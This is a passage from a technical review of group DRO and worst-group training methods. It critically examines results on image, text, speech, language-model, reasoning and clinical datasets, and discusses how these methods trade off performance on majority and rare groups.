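Subsampling processed 7 to 55 times fewer examples than group DRO on the three large datasets, but slightly more on Waterbirds, where it took 175 passes through its subsample of 224 images. Group-balanced sampling processed fewer examples than group DRO on all four datasets. The best epoch is only a rough guide to speed, but there is no sign in these figures that training on the worst group's loss is faster than balancing the groups.

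### The MultiNLI exception

Group DRO's lead of 8.4 points over the next best method on MultiNLI is far larger than the variation between runs.

Idrissi and colleagues attribute this lead to how weak the misleading cue is. Only 7% of the sentence pairs contain a negation word, so a model has to learn other features to do well. Balancing removes the link between negation and contradiction completely, but subsampling discards most of the data to do so. Idrissi and colleagues argue that balanced sampling has a similar effect when training stops early, because the model has not yet seen all the common examples. Group DRO can set the weights according to the losses, so it need not remove the link completely.

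The argument about lost data fits subsampling better than balanced sampling. Subsampling keeps only 4,563 of the 191,504 pairs without a negation word, or 2.4%. The best run with balanced sampling lasted two epochs and would have seen about 66% of them, yet its accuracy was only 0.7 points higher. If missing data were the main problem, this difference should have been much larger. (For CelebA, Idrissi and colleagues estimate that balanced sampling sees 44% of the majority examples in three epochs. Their formula gives about 44% after one epoch and 83% after three.)

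The weights themselves are a more likely cause. Balanced sampling raises the share of pairs with a negation word from 7% to 50%, so half the training examples contain an unusual kind of sentence. Some of those pairs may also be easy and need little extra weight. Group DRO would give easy groups less weight and hard ones more, consistent with the convex theory for groups that differ in difficulty. A direct test would be to train with the average of group DRO's weights, held fixed from the start. If this also reached 78%, the benefit would come from finding better weights rather than from changing them during training.

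### Group labels for choosing the model

All these results depend on group labels in the validation data. Choosing models by average validation accuracy lowers group DRO's accuracy by 14.9 points and the balanced methods' accuracy by different amounts.

| Training method | Chosen by worst-group accuracy | Chosen by average accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 73.5 | 57.9 | 15.6 |
| Group-balanced sampling | 78.4 | 61.2 | 17.2 |
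| Subsampled groups | 78.8 | 68.4 | 10.4 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 65.6 | 14.9 |

Without group labels for validation, subsampling is 2.8 points ahead of group DRO. Its accuracy was more stable during long training, so picking the wrong epoch probably lowered it less. The choice of model changes group DRO's mean accuracy by 14.9 points, while replacing group DRO with balanced sampling lowers it by only 2.1.

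The labels don't help much if the rare groups are tiny. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested this with nine small image datasets, each containing a misleading cue. Eight of them each have 800 training images, with 8 in each rare group, and 200 validation images, with 2 in each rare group. The ninth contains microscope images of ovarian follicles, and its smallest group has 93 training images.

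If a rare group has two validation images, the measured accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that is right 60% of the time on the group has a 36% chance of getting both right and a 16% chance of getting both wrong. Choosing among many settings and epochs by this measure therefore depends largely on luck.

In one extreme case, on photographs of faces with a misleading watermark, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 4.8% with the true group labels and 40.8% with labels from an automatic clustering method, although only 20% of the images that the clustering method assigned to one rare group belonged there. Delzer and Bender attribute such cases, where inaccurate labels give better results than true ones, mainly to unreliable model selection.

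### Retraining the last layer on balanced data

Delzer and Bender also compared group DRO with deep feature reweighting, a form of balancing that retrains only a network's last layer on a subset with equal numbers of examples from every group. For each dataset, they applied both methods to the same average-loss network. Over the nine datasets, the average worst-group accuracy was 22.3% before correction, 35.8% after deep feature reweighting and 48.4% after group DRO. Group DRO had the higher accuracy on seven of the nine.

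The maximum may not explain this difference, because the two methods also differ in other ways. Group DRO could change every layer and used all the training images. Deep feature reweighting changed one layer and, on eight of the datasets, used only 32 images. The network already classified most of these correctly, so the loss was close to zero at the start. The method's developers recommend using fresh images for this step, but Delzer and Bender reused training images so that every method had the same data. On the follicle images, where the balanced subset had 372 images, deep feature reweighting was ahead by 4 points. The study did not include the right comparison, which would have been retraining the whole network with balanced sampling.

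Group DRO was also much slower, usually needing several hundred epochs and sometimes more than a thousand, compared with a few for deep feature reweighting. Because there was so little data, even the longest run took less than two hours.

The best method overall averaged 63.4%. It generates altered images that change the misleading cue but not the true class, and a teacher network checks their labels. The teacher stood in for a human expert and was trained on balanced data, so this method had information the others lacked. With eight images in a rare group, more information about that group seems to help more than weighting it better.

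### Learning how far the weights may move

Balanced sampling and worst-group training can also be the two ends of one scale. For a given model, choose the weights that solve

maximise over q: q₁L₁ + … + qₖLₖ − (τ/2) × ((q₁ − 1/k)² + … + (qₖ − 1/k)²)

The second part penalizes moving away from equal weights, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. At τ = 0, all the weight goes to the worst group. As τ grows, the weights approach 1/k each, which is balanced sampling. With group losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the weights are 0, 0 and 1 at τ = 0.1; 0, 0.3 and 0.7 at τ = 1; and about 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37 at τ = 10.

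Shen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Penalty-Based First-Order Methods for Bilevel Optimization*, learn τ during training instead of trying several values. The lower level of their method trains the network's last layer on the training data, using the weights above. The upper level adjusts τ and the earlier layers to reduce the worst-group loss on the validation data. They compared this method with group DRO under weak and strong weight penalties.

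| Dataset and weight penalty | Worst group: group DRO | Worst group: learned τ | All examples: group DRO | All examples: learned τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, 0.0001 | 42.0 | 86.1 | 94.8 | 91.1 |
| CelebA, 0.1 | 85.4 | 87.5 | 93.7 | 90.3 |
| Waterbirds, 0.0001 | 76.5 | 83.6 | 97.3 | 90.1 |
| Waterbirds, 1.0 | 84.2 | 87.1 | 96.1 | 90.9 |

The new method gains 2 to 3 points on the worst group when the penalty is strong. With a weak penalty, it gains 44 points on CelebA, where group DRO fits the training data but fails on new images of blond men. Its average accuracy is 3.4 to 7.2 points lower than group DRO's, though Shen, He and colleagues describe the two as close.

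Not all of this is due to τ. The upper level trains most of the network on validation data, which group DRO uses only to choose a model. In CelebA, this adds 182 images of blond men, whose loss gets a high weight whenever they are the worst validation group. The last layer never trains on these images, so memorising the training set no longer brings the upper-level loss to zero.

Three of the same researchers extended the method in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (Shen, Lin and Wang, 2026). They tested it on data in which the rare group differs between training and testing. In their version of CelebA, for instance, the blond men in the training and validation data have no glasses, while all 116 blond men in the test data wear them. They left out the standard benchmarks because existing methods already perform similarly there and further tuning brings no improvement,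 which agrees with the results of Idrissi and colleagues on most datasets.

| Dataset | Worst group: group DRO | Worst group: last layer retrained on balanced data | Worst group: learned τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, some rotated | 71.3 | 62.9 | 73.9 |
| CelebA, glasses only in the test | 59.2 | 65.5 | 77.0 |
| CivilComments, changed mix of comments | 34.8 | 40.8 | 57.9 |

The gains are large on the last two datasets, and another experiment helps locate their source. Shen, Lin and Wang also tested versions that protect against small changes in each example's internal features. An existing single-level method of this kind averaged 62.0% over the three datasets. The two-level version averaged 69.8% with τ fixed at zero and the size of the protected changes chosen by a search, and 71.8% when both were learned. Most of the improvement therefore came with two-level training, before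 the weights were free to move towards balance. Neither paper reports a two-level run with equal weights, so their results do not show whether the maximum was necessary.

The time saved also depends on the dataset. On CelebA, one run of the full two-level method took 129 seconds, compared with 3,145 for the single-level method. But the two-level method took 16 times as long as the single-level method on the digits and 6 times as long on CivilComments. These figures are for single runs, and the single-level method needed a search over 16 settings. Including that search, the two methods took about the same time on the digits, and the two-level method was faster on the other two datasets.

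## Applied studies in speech, language models and medicine

Most benchmark groups are based on a misleading cue that the researchers already knew about, whereas groups in applied work come from the task itself, such as the languages a speech recogniser must transcribe or the subjects a language model must learn. Losses in these applied groups are often on different scales, so the group with the highest loss may not be the one on which the model performs worst. Plain group DRO works poorly in this situation, and recent applied studies mostly use modified versions.

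The studies also use different baselines. In the speech study, the average-loss baseline already gives each language an equal share of training. The language-model studies, including a medical one, compare against unbalanced training or another weighting rule, so their gains could come from a better balance of the data alone.

### Why long recordings have high losses

Bartelds and colleagues train speech recognisers with the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss. The model cuts a recording into short slices and predicts a character or a blank for each. Many sequences of predictions give the same transcript, since a character can last for one slice or several. The model's probability for the transcript is the sum of the probabilities of all these sequences, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that sum.

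The probability of each sequence is a product with one factor per slice, so it shrinks as the recording gets longer. If the model gives the right symbol a probability of 0.98 in every slice, a single sequence has a loss of about 2 for 100 slices and about 10 for 500, although the predictions are equally good. Longer recordings also allow more sequences, but this usually offsets only part of the increase in loss.

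The effect can make group DRO give too much weight to the wrong language. In one set of six languages, recordings average 8.1 seconds in Spanish and 2.6 seconds in Min Nan, a Chinese language. A model trained on the average loss gets 1.8% of Spanish characters wrong, compared with 60.8% for Min Nan. Bartelds and colleagues found that group DRO gave Spanish a larger weight even though it was among the best-transcribed languages. The lowest attainable loss also differs between languages because of their sounds and the recording conditions. Subtracting it from each language's loss would help, but there is no easy and reliable way to estimate it for speech.

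Dividing each loss by the length of the recording raised the error rate of the worst language under group DRO from 86.6% to 91.5% with MMS, a speech model pretrained on 1,406 languages. Dividing by the length of the transcript raised it to 170.7%. The error rate counts wrong, missing and extra characters as a share of the correct transcript, so it can exceed 100%. Dividing by length also shrinks the gradients of the longest recordings, which contain the most information.

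CTC-DRO instead combines the single-language batches with the softer weight rule described earlier. It adds up the losses in each batch, whereas group DRO averages them.

### Speech recognition against a balanced baseline

Bartelds and colleagues tested five sets of six languages, with one hour of training audio and ten minutes of test audio per language. For two of the sets, they also trained on all the available audio, which differs in amount between languages. They fine-tuned MMS and XLS-R, a similar model pretrained on 128 languages, in each of these seven setups, giving 14 comparisons.

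The average-loss baseline uses the same single-language batches as CTC-DRO, so equal shares of audio alone cannot explain a difference between the two. The group DRO runs use ordinary mixed batches. The table shows character error rates in percent, averaged over the comparisons.

| Training audio | Measured on | Average loss | Group DRO | CTC-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour per language (10 comparisons) | worst language | 57.0 | 55.4 | 43.9 |
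| | all languages | 20.1 | 24.9 | 18.4 |
| All available audio (4 comparisons) | worst language | 80.9 | 98.9 | 57.5 |
| | all languages | 27.2 | 39.7 | 21.2 |

Plain group DRO raised the average error in all 14 comparisons. In seven of them it also raised the error of the worst language, which it is meant to lower. CTC-DRO lowered the worst-language error in all 14 comparisons and the average error in 13.

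CTC-DRO's largest gains come where the baseline barely works. With all the available audio, XLS-R had an error rate of 97.2% on Cantonese under average-loss training and 51.4% under CTC-DRO, though transcripts with that many errors would still be close to useless. In the third set, where the baseline's worst error was about 34%, CTC-DRO gained 2.9 points with MMS and 1.0 with XLS-R. These smaller gains may be due to chance, because over four random seeds CTC-DRO was on average 0.7 points better than the baseline with MMS and 1.5 points worse with XLS-R.

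In the first set, the average gains over four seeds were 2.1 points with MMS and 17.9 with XLS-R, but the XLS-R baseline had a standard deviation of 15 points across seeds. The other sets had larger gains, but each was run with only one seed.

Model selection probably also favoured CTC-DRO. The researchers tried six combinations of its two extra settings and kept the one with the lowest worst-language error on validation data. For the baseline, they tuned the learning rate and seem to have kept the version with the lowest validation loss. The choice of settings can make a large difference, since the Cantonese validation error for XLS-R on the second set ranged from 45.2% to 94.1% across the six combinations. On the image and text benchmarks, selecting by worst-group accuracy instead of average accuracy raised the worst-group accuracy of average-loss training by about 16 points, so the baseline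 here should also have been selected by worst-language error.

Another experiment used the fifth set, where Japanese was the baseline's worst language, and removed one change at a time. The table shows the error of the worst language.

| Method | MMS | XLS-R |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 90.0 | 114.8 |
| Group DRO | 62.2 | 92.9 |
| New weight rule without the new batches | 84.6 | 115.2 |
| New batches without the new weight rule | 102.1 | 194.2 |
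| CTC-DRO (both) | 57.5 | 71.5 |

Each change on its own did worse than plain group DRO. One likely reason is that summing the losses in a batch gives larger values than the averages group DRO uses, so the exponential rule moves the weights faster. With the new batches and the old rule, MMS failed on every language, with an average error of 97.9%.

The recorded weights fit this explanation. Plain group DRO put nearly all the weight on one language for long stretches of training. Under CTC-DRO, only the weights for German and English ever fell below 0.1, and both languages had low error rates.

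The gains were smaller with 18 languages and one hour of audio for each. The worst-language error fell from 66.1% to 60.2% with MMS and from 94.9% to 86.2% with XLS-R. In the XLS-R run, the error on Mandarin fell from 94.9% to 78.8%, but the error on Khmer rose from 67.7% to 86.2%, and Khmer became the worst language.

### Choosing how much to train on each subject

*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) uses group DRO to decide how much text from each source to include in a language model's training data. The method first trains a small model with group DRO to find a weight for each source, then uses these weights to mix the training data for a larger model. The weights stay fixed while the larger model trains, which avoids the instability of adjusting them during training.

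Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, adjust the group weights during the main training run instead. In distillation, a small student model learns to imitate a larger or more specialised teacher. Their student has 3 billion parameters. The groups are mathematics, code and following instructions, and each has its own teacher. The student answers a prompt, and the loss measures how far its probabilities for each next word or word piece are from those of the teacher for that subject.

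Each method ran for 150 updates of 1,024 prompts. Accuracy is hard to compare between subjects, so the table shows the percentage of the original gap between student and teacher that each method closed, calculated from the average of two tests per subject. A value above 100 means the student scored higher than its teacher.

| Method | Mathematics | Code | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mixture | 88 | 84 | 76 |
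| Group DRO | 99 | 104 | 112 |
| Mixture based on recent progress | 105 | 102 | 114 |
| Revised method | 122 | 114 | 116 |

Group DRO raises the lowest figure from 76% to 99%, but a difference in how the two methods sampled prompts could account for all of the gain. The fixed mixture sampled in proportion to the number of prompts available, with about 21% for mathematics, 27% for code and 52% for instructions. Group DRO sampled 40%, 40% and 20%, then reweighted the losses. The study has no run with these shares and no reweighting.

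Chen and colleagues also found that the subject with the highest loss changed 52 times in 145 updates during group DRO training. Excluding a few sudden spikes, the gap between the highest and second-highest losses was smaller than one standard deviation of the noise more than half the time, so the "worst group" was often just the one with the noisiest loss.

The spikes caused a longer-lasting problem. At one point, the loss on code rose to about 30 times its typical level within a dozen updates. Code's weight went from 0.30 to 0.56 and stayed high until the end, even after code was no longer the worst subject. This happened because, under the exponential rule, every past loss continues to affect the weight. With the step size used here, 0.03, a single loss of 30 multiplies a group's weight by exp(0.9), or about 2.5, relative to a group with a loss of zero.

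The revised method starts from a mixture that favours subjects whose losses are still high but falling quickly. It makes three changes:

1. It limits each new loss to between about 0.6 and 1.65 times the recent median, so that one spike has little effect.
2. It keeps the shares closer to equal when the differences between subjects are small compared with the noise.
3. It gives more prompts to a subject whose loss has risen above its own previous lowest level, up to twice the subject's starting share.

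Only the third change is a form of worst-group training, and it seems to have contributed very little. Mean accuracy over the six tests was 32.91% for the full method and 32.89% without the third change. It fell to 32.59% without the first change and to 32.31% without the second. These were single runs, so small differences mean little, but there is no sign that protecting the worst subject caused the overall gain.

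### Grouping problems by difficulty

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a language model writes several answers to a problem and a program rewards the correct ones. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* trains three sizes of the Qwen3 model this way on about 14,000 mathematics problems. The groups are ten difficulty levels, based on how often at least one of eight recent answers to a problem was correct. A problem changes groups as the model gets better at it.

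The baseline, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples the problems uniformly, generates four answers to each, and scores each answer by comparing its reward with the average for the same problem. The paper tests two changes separately. One multiplies the updates from each group by a weight that grows with a running average of the group's loss. The other keeps the average at four answers per problem but divides the answers unevenly between the groups.

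The second change relies on the result that, for a fixed total, the number of answers per problem should be proportional to the standard deviation of the gradient. Suppose two equally common groups have gradient variances of 1 and 9. Their standard deviations are 1 and 3, so with an average of four answers per problem, the best split is two for the first group and six for the second. This cuts the average variance from 1.25, with four answers each, to 1.0.

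The table shows how often at least one of eight answers was correct, in percent, averaged over the test sets.

| Model size | GRPO | Weighted groups | Reallocated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

Both changes gain 5 to 7 points. These results come from the best checkpoint of each run, and the table doesn't include variation between runs, but the gains are similar at all three sizes.

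The weighted version is less clearly worst-group training. GRPO shifts the rewards so that they average zero over the answers to each problem. Just before an update, the reward part of the printed loss is therefore zero for every group, however hard its problems are, leaving only a penalty for moving away from the original model. The loss can change once an update begins, but it is a strange measure of difficulty.

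Extra weight also cannot help with a problem the model never solves. If all four answers are wrong, they have the same reward, so comparing them gives GRPO no training signal. According to the paper's summary, later in training more weight goes to groups 6 to 8, where at least one of eight answers is correct 60% to 90% of the time. These may well be the most useful problems to train on, but they are clearly not the group the model handles worst.

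A smaller experiment did measure worst-group accuracy, on MATH, a set of competition problems. With one answer per problem, worst-group accuracy was 33.9% for GRPO, 37.7% for group DRO with groups based on the problems' classes, and 39.6% for the new weighting. The existing group DRO method therefore achieved about two-thirds of the new weighting's gain over GRPO.

None of these comparisons includes a run that weights the difficulty groups equally. The baseline weights each group by the number of problems it contains. Even a crude rule, such as skipping problems that the model always solves, might have achieved part of the improvement.

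### Messages between patients and clinicians

Fodeh and colleagues use worst-group training to find rare but clinically important behaviour in secure messages between patients and clinicians. The model labels what a sentence does, such as giving information or sharing a decision, and marks the words that support the label. It uses nine main labels, called codes, and 38 more specific sub-codes. The training data comes from 448 messages and the test data from 752, all from Yale New Haven Health.

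The researchers tried five ways of grouping sentences by their labels or number of labels, from the nine codes to combinations of code, sub-code and number of labels. A sentence with several labels can belong to several groups, and its loss then counts partly towards each.

Training used batches of only three examples per device, so most groups were usually missing from a batch. These are about the worst conditions for plain group DRO, which is why STaR-DRO keeps running averages of the group losses. The first of the three epochs used ordinary fine-tuning, and the group weights took effect in the other two.

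Suppose STaR-DRO is training on nine groups with its multipliers capped at 20. An equal share of the weight is about 0.11 per group. A group with a weight of 0.2 has its loss multiplied by about 4.4, and a group with a weight below 0.11 keeps a multiplier of 1. The easier groups still lose some influence because the program divides the total by the sum of the multipliers.

The table shows F1 scores for four sizes of the Llama language model. Each cell gives the score for codes, then for sub-codes.

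| Model size | Ordinary fine-tuning | Group DRO | STaR-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 77.9, 63.2 | 75.9, 61.9 | 77.8, 64.5 |
| 3 billion | 78.9, 64.9 | 76.7, 63.6 | 80.0, 66.0 |
| 8 billion | 78.6, 66.5 | 76.9, 64.3 | 79.8, 66.8 |
| 70 billion | 79.2, 67.8 | 80.0, 68.7 | 81.5, 69.3 |

Plain group DRO did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the three smaller models. STaR-DRO improved the scores by about one point on average. The paper reports gains on both codes and sub-codes at all four sizes, but its figures show that the score for codes on the smallest model dropped slightly, from 77.86 to 77.78.

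Clearer instructions in the prompt raised the average score for codes under ordinary fine-tuning by 4.5 points, and adding STaR-DRO raised it by another 1.1. Most of the gain from clearer instructions came from the smallest model, which improved by 11.3 points. On the largest model, STaR-DRO helped more, adding 2.2 points compared with 0.3 for clearer instructions.

These scores pool all the labels, and two common codes account for more than 65% of them, so a change in accuracy on the rare codes could have little effect on the total. Fodeh and colleagues compared validation losses for each group separately. Across eight models from three families, STaR-DRO had a lower loss than ordinary fine-tuning in 70 of 72 combinations of model and group. Its average group loss was 21.3% lower than that of ordinary fine-tuning and 14.8% lower than that of plain group DRO.

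A lower loss does not always mean better labels, though. The two percentages imply that plain group DRO also lowered the average group loss by roughly 8% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, although its F1 scores were lower on most of the Llama models. A model can lower its loss by being less confident in its mistakes, without correcting any of them. Stronger regularisation also lowered the loss in all nine groups in one of their experiments, so some of the improvement could come from regularisation instead of the group weights.

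The baseline here is fine-tuning on the unbalanced data. Repeating the rare codes more often or giving them a fixed higher weight would be much simpler than STaR-DRO. Without a comparison against these simpler methods, a hospital with the same problem can't tell whether it needs STaR-DRO.

### Training time

Most of these methods add little computation, but they do not necessarily train faster. With one hour of audio per language, the speech models took 24,665 seconds to train on the average loss and 24,986 with CTC-DRO, an increase of 1.3%. With all the available audio, the increase was 1.6%. Both methods trained for 40 epochs, and Bartelds and colleagues did not measure how long each took to reach a given error rate.

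In the distillation study, the revised method took 747.5 seconds per update early in training, compared with 762.6 for plain group DRO. Choosing the mixture takes 0.039 milliseconds. Over the whole run, the revised method was 5.6% faster per update than the mixture based on recent progress, because its student wrote shorter answers, but each method ran for a fixed 150 updates. The reasoning study also holds a quantity fixed, the average number of answers per problem. It shows higher accuracy for the same number of answers, but computing time can still differ because some answers are longer than others.

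Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) make the most direct claim of faster training in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*. The paper mainly proves that an algorithm finds a good solution to a worst-group problem for a single artificial neuron, one of the few non-convex cases with such a proof. They also tried the algorithm's weight update in continued pretraining of a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. The groups were six sources of text, and their mixture changed during training.

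Cao and colleagues compared their rule for adjusting the mixture with a baseline they call DoReMi. This baseline adjusts the group weights while the main model trains, whereas the original DoReMi fixes them beforehand with a small model. Their rule adds a penalty for moving away from equal weights and extrapolates the group weights from their recent changes. It reached an average accuracy of 47.87% on eleven tasks after 33.6 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and they report that the baseline needed at least 1.5 times as much training to match it.

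The 1.5-times figure is measured in tokens and depends on very small differences in accuracy. The researchers tested the model every 8.4 million tokens, so 1.5 times as much training is a difference of only two tests. At most tests, the new rule led by between 0.04 and 0.96 points. At the end of the run, after 92.4 million tokens, it led by 0.96 points, but about two-thirds of this came from one task, a set of yes-or-no questions. On the other ten tasks, its average lead was 0.34 points.

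The run was also tiny for pretraining, with less than one token for every ten parameters, and Cao and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary. It compared two methods that both adjust group weights, and did not include average-loss training or a fixed mixture. The result may be a reason to try the new weight update, but it does not show whether worst-group training is faster than average-loss training.

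## What the majority group loses

Most studies so far report the worst group's gain and the average accuracy over all examples. On the image and text benchmarks, that average usually fell by about 1 to 3 points under group DRO, but some experiments found no drop. The size of the drop depends mainly on whether one model can predict well for every group at once.

### When one model can serve every group

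Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, work out the conditions for a model that can represent any function and has unlimited data. With squared loss, each group's loss has two parts:

group's loss = lowest attainable loss + mean of (group's own best prediction − shared prediction)²

Group weights can change only the second part. For each input, the shared prediction is a weighted mean of the groups' own best predictions, so increasing a group's weight moves the shared prediction towards that group's best prediction.

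The second part is zero for every group if each label has the same probability given the input in all groups. It is also zero if the input determines the group, because the model can then predict differently for each group. In both cases, the majority group loses nothing, whatever weights are used.

The groups conflict only when inputs that look the same have different labels in different groups. Suppose two groups of patients have identical test results, and the model can't see which group a patient belongs to. The majority group contains 90% of the patients, and 80% of that group have the disease. In the rare group, 40% do. The lowest possible loss is 0.16 for the majority group and 0.24 for the rare group, but no single prediction achieves both.

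| Objective | Prediction | Majority's loss | Rare group's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.76 | 0.162 | 0.370 | 0.182 |
| Equal group weights | 0.60 | 0.200 | 0.280 | 0.208 |
| Worst-group loss | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Worst-group training lowers the rare group's loss by 0.12 and raises the majority's by 0.09. The majority is nine times as large, so the average loss rises. If the hospital recorded one more test that distinguished the groups, the model could reach the lowest attainable loss on both.

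In practice, groups can also conflict in ways that this theory leaves out. A model that is too small may fit one group better only by fitting another worse, even when the same labeling rule holds for both, as with the constant-output model. A strong weight penalty can have the same effect. Limits outside the model can also create conflicts, and *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) separates the losses that a fairness method causes from those that limited resources make unavoidable. If a clinic has a fixed number of follow-up appointments and all are in use, giving more to one group means giving fewer to another, however good the model is.

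### A group that no model can fit

The majority can also lose needlessly. Suppose 30% of the labels in group A and 2% of those in group B are wrong at random. With the logarithmic loss that most classifiers use, a model's loss cannot fall below about 0.6 on A and 0.1 on B unless it memorises the wrong labels.

Once A's loss reaches 0.6, the worst-group loss cannot fall further. B's loss can then rise from 0.1 to as much as 0.6 without changing the maximum, so a model with losses of 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B is just as good by this objective as one with 0.6 and 0.1.

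The exponential weight rule makes this more likely, because A's weight keeps growing as long as its loss is the highest. A's gradient averages zero by then, so even a tiny weight on B would eventually lower B's loss, but training may well end before that happens.

Economists would call the model with losses of 0.6 and 0.5 Pareto dominated, because another model is at least as good for both groups and better for one. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) also defines a weaker kind of dominance, in which the other model must be better for every group. No model dominates the wasteful one in this sense, because group A can't improve. Martinez and colleagues therefore minimise the worst-group loss only over models that no other model dominates, a condition they call "no unnecessary harm". Any minimiser of a weighted loss meets this condition if every group has a positive weight. A floor under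 the weights would therefore help, and CTC-DRO's softer rule has a similar effect. But when groups do conflict, a floor keeps some weight on groups that are already doing well.

Konti and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which all patients come from the same population and the groups differ only in which tests they took. The largest group, with 4,000 patients, took tests so noisy that its lowest attainable loss is 1.01, barely better than the 1.10 of a model that ignores the tests. The smallest group, with 100 patients, took very informative tests and could reach 0.15. Group DRO brought the largest group to within 0.02 of its lowest attainable loss but left the smallest 0.51 above its own, hardly better than the 0.53 under average-loss training. The smallest group gained so little because group DRO focused on the majority group, which had the highest loss even though no model could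 fit it well.

### Excess loss instead of loss

The most direct remedy is to train on the worst group's excess loss, which is the part above its lowest attainable loss. In the example with attainable losses of 0.6 and 0.1, all the weight would move to B once A reached 0.6. In the disease example, the excess losses are equal at a prediction of 0.6, which lowers the majority's loss from 0.25 to 0.20 but raises the rare group's from 0.25 to 0.28, because the objective allows a higher loss for a group that is harder to predict.

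On the artificial data, this lowered the smallest group's excess loss from 0.51 to 0.39, but with only six runs, that difference is less than two standard errors. The evidence is stronger when the groups have no tests in common. The largest excess loss then fell from 0.27 to 0.12 with 100 patients in the rare group, and from 0.46 to 0.20 with 30. In a more extreme version of the first set-up, with 20,000 patients in the largest group and 30 in the smallest, the smallest group had both the highest loss and the highest excess loss. Both objectives therefore favoured that group and gave about the same results.

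With real data, nobody knows the lowest attainable losses. Konti and colleagues estimate them by training small models on each group alone and testing them on held-out patients from that group. They then subtract a margin for uncertainty on two of their three datasets, since an estimate that is too high would hide a group's room for improvement. The three datasets are:

- NHANES, a US health survey, with 17,005 adults grouped by how much of the assessment they completed
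- Fed-Heart, with 920 heart patients from four hospitals, which are the groups
- EMBED, with 128,680 breast-exam records grouped by the available imaging views

The table compares three objectives on the same network. The highest group accuracy is the lowest accuracy plus the reported gap between the groups.

| Dataset | Objective | Highest group loss | Largest excess loss | Lowest group accuracy | Highest group accuracy |
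|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHANES | Average loss | 0.607 | 0.328 | 60.2% | 72.4% |
| | Worst-group loss | 0.547 | 0.275 | 65.8% | 75.2% |
| | Worst-group excess loss | 0.541 | 0.264 | 64.3% | 74.4% |
| Fed-Heart | Average loss | 0.579 | 0.230 | 74.6% | 93.5% |
| | Worst-group loss | 0.589 | 0.197 | 75.0% | 93.5% |
| | Worst-group excess loss | 0.558 | 0.276 | 74.5% | 93.5% |
| EMBED | Average loss | 3.485 | 2.587 | 63.5% | 77.5% |
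| | Worst-group loss | 1.049 | 0.177 | 63.8% | 77.9% |
| | Worst-group excess loss | 1.057 | 0.165 | 65.5% | 77.8% |

Training on excess loss makes little difference on NHANES and EMBED. On NHANES the estimated attainable losses range only from 0.24 to 0.28, so subtracting them hardly changes the ranking of the groups. On Fed-Heart the method does worse than plain group DRO even on excess loss, which it is meant to lower. Konti and colleagues attribute this to unreliable estimates for the small hospitals. For the Swiss hospital, with 123 patients, the margin reduces the estimate from 0.238 to 0.076, which alone could account for much of an apparent excess of 0.2. The tuning may have contributed too, since they chose the weights' step size by worst-group loss rather than by excess loss.

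The full method also pulls the groups' internal features together. The paper reports up to 79% lower worst-group loss than earlier methods, a figure that comes from a version of EMBED in which the groups share no imaging views. The full method's worst-group loss there was 1.051, while plain group DRO on the same network reached 1.004, so excess loss does not explain the improvement.

The last column shows that the best-served group did at least as well under both worst-group objectives as under average-loss training. This is encouraging for the majority, although the best-served group may not be the largest. On EMBED, the lowest group loss stayed at about 0.51 while the highest fell from 3.5 to about 1.05. This fits the theory of Martinez and colleagues, because each group has its own encoder, the part of the network that processes the raw features. The model's predictions can therefore always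 take the patient's group into account, and improving one group need not interfere much with another.

Osama, Zachariah and Stoica (2022), in *Robust Learning in Heterogeneous Contexts*, combine excess loss with a limit on the weights. They consider only mixes of groups that are statistically plausible given the training data, at a 99% confidence level. In one test, a simulated shop must choose how much to stock under ten conditions, one of which accounts for 70% of the data.

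| Method | Excess loss, worst condition | Excess loss, usual mix |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 105 | 23 |
| Worst-group loss | 80 | 25 |
| Excess loss with plausible mixes | 60 | 28 |

Compared with average-loss training, the method cuts excess loss by 43% in the worst condition but raises it by 22% under the usual mix. It offers less protection as the dataset grows, because fewer mixes remain plausible, and with unlimited data it becomes average-loss training. That is reasonable if the only worry is a small sample, but it gives no protection if the mix changes after training.

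### Averaging several of the worst groups

*Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* proposes another remedy, minimising the average of the m highest group losses so that one outlying group can't dominate. This doesn't require estimates of what is attainable. It is the same as worst-group training with every group's weight capped at 1/m. With m = 1 it is ordinary worst-group training, and with m equal to the number of groups it weights all groups equally.

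Suppose one of ten groups is stuck at 0.6. With m = 2, half the weight is wasted on that group, but the other half goes to the worst of the remaining nine. If two groups are stuck, m has to be at least 3. For convex losses, the method needs no more examples than worst-group training, up to constant factors.

Averaging the loss over the m worst groups can hurt the worst group when it could still improve. With m = 2, a model with losses of 0.7 and 0.2 in its two worst groups scores better than one with 0.5 in both, because its average is 0.45 rather than 0.5. The user has to choose m, and setting it too high removes much of the protection the method was meant to provide.

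### Outliers within the data

When individual examples cause the trouble, Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler suggest two standard tricks. One is the random subsample described earlier, which needs much more data when there is more than one outlier. In their worked case, the subsample keeps one example in 100 if there is one outlier and one in 1,000 if there are ten, so a dataset of 20,000 with ten outliers is reduced to 20 examples. The accompanying guarantee would require about 46,000 rare examples to start with, more than twice the size of the whole dataset.

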